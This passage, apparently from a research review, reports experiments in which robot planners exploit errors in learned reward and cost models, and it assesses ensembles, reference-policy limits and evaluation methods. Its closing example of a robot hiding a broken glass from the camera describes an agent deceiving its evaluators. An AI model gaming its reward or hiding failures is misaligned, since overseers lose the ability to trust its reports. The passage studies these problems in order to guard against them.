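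| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 simulated labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 simulated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy without search | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Hard search, true reward | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |
| Gentle search, learned reward | 480 | 468 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| Hard search, learned reward | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
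| Average of five models, more even weights | 485 | 448 | 538 | 219 | 360 |
| Five models, cautious estimate | 295 | 374 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| Search strength set from 100 ranked pairs | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

Hard search on the learned reward did worse than both gentle search and the cloned policy on all five measures. With the true reward, hard search beat the cloned policy everywhere except on Hopper, so most of the damage came from errors in the learned reward.

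The human labels gave the worst result, although people correctly ranked 97.6% of the pairs they decided. The drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. Bakshi and Bose trace this to the 55 of 300 pairs that people couldn't tell apart. The planner compares many similar plans, so it depends on the order of close cases, which those answers don't supply.

#### Ensembles and cautious estimates

An ensemble is a group of models trained on the same answers from different starting points. Averaging their scores can cancel some of their individual errors. A cautious estimate also subtracts the models' disagreement from the average, so a plan does well only if all the models give it a high score.

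The cautious estimate raised the return from 504 to 801 on the drawer task with simulated labels, but it made little difference with human labels and none on the plate task. Bakshi and Bose think it works when the planner reaches unfamiliar situations that the models score differently. It fails when all the models make the same mistake. The models' disagreement understated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8. Agreement among several cost models is therefore weak evidence that a plan is harmless.

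#### Staying close to a reference policy

Another remedy is to limit how far the agent may move from a reference policy, here the cloned one. Bakshi and Bose prove that, at a single step,

true gain ≥ apparent gain − σ × s

Here σ is the spread of the model's errors over the 256 plans, and s measures how unevenly the planner weights them. If the planner spreads its weight equally over the best k plans, s is √(256/k − 1).

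Suppose the learned scores follow a bell curve with a spread of 1, and σ is 0.5. The highest-scoring plan appears about 2.8 better than average, but s is about 16, so in the worst case it is 5.2 worse than average. The 64 highest-scoring plans appear only 1.27 better on average, but s is 1.73, so they are still about 0.4 better in the worst case. If σ is as large as the spread of the scores, no choice guarantees a gain, and the cautious decision is not to search.

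To estimate σ, Bakshi and Bose ranked 100 pairs of the planner's own plans by their true return and checked how many the model put in the same order. Setting the search strength from this estimate was the safest method they tested. On the drawer and plate tasks, it succeeded in every run but got only 86% to 94% of the cloned policy's return. With the human labels, it didn't search at all. Limiting the search in this way protects people only if the reference policy is itself safe.

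A robot in use would need a person to rank the 100 pairs. When the person who had labelled the training data ranked them, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs, compared with 10 of 10 when someone else did. The rule can't detect mistakes that the model shares with the person checking it.

Other studies also found problems with limiting how far an agent departs from familiar behaviour. Tien and colleagues penalised behaviour unlike the training data, using a second network to estimate the penalty. Results got worse, apparently because the agent exploited errors in that network too. Luo and colleagues found that gentler training only slowed the rise in wrong-drawer failures, because the reference policy already sometimes opened the wrong drawer and doing so scored well.

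Labelling the planner's own behaviour helped most. Bakshi and Bose kept the total at 500 simulated labels for the drawer but used half of them on the planner's own runs. The return under hard search rose from 504 to 834. With the cautious estimate it reached 975, which was better than the cloned policy. This supports continuing to query while using a cautious estimate. However, the tasks were simulated, the networks were small, and the study measured return rather than unsafe events.

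### What an evaluation has to measure

Researchers usually check a reward or cost model by measuring how often it predicts new comparisons correctly. These comparisons normally come from the same source as the training data, so the check doesn't cover the behaviour that the model will later encourage. In Bakshi and Bose's tests, the drawer model trained on 500 labels predicted 88% of new comparisons correctly, but its scores for the planner's own plans had a correlation of only 0.07 with the plans' true returns.

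Rare hazards also have little effect on an average. If 2% of test pairs depend on a hazard and the model gets all of them wrong, it can still be 98% accurate. Luo and colleagues found that a random success scored higher than a random failure 85% of the time. When the failure was a wrong-drawer run, the figure was 54%, barely better than guessing. For the other failures, which made up 83% of the total, it works out at about 91%.

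An evaluation therefore has to run the trained policy and count unsafe events under the true cost, separately from task success. The count has to include successful runs, because a robot can do damage while completing its task. In the drawer task, wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9 points, but the share of all runs in which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 15.7 points. The evaluation has to report the worst runs as well as the average, since learned costs can underestimate a heavy tail.

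Ordinary test runs provide little evidence about rare situations. If a policy has no accident in 3,000 independent runs, its true accident rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Starting tests in dangerous situations is more efficient. Suppose a car meets an icy junction once in 1,000 runs and crashes there 10% of the time. A hundred ordinary runs have about a 1% chance of including such a crash, while a hundred runs that start at the junction would include about ten. But the tester has to think of the icy junction first, and has to know how often cars meet it to estimate the overall risk.

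A designer can test the learned signal before training. Luo and colleagues run the initial policy, have a person or a simulator label the outcome of each run, and compare the average learned score for each outcome. If the bad outcome scores higher than the runs it could replace, they predict that training will make it more common. This was right in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. The test took 120 to 512 runs, compared with 5,040 for one round of training. The same test could compare unsafe runs with the rest, but it can't reveal a danger that the initial policy never encounters.

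When nobody can write down the true cost, people have to judge the test runs as well. These judges should be different people from those who trained the model, and they need to see more than the original clips showed, such as other camera angles, sensor records and what happened afterwards. Otherwise, a robot that learned to hide a broken glass from the camera would pass the test too.
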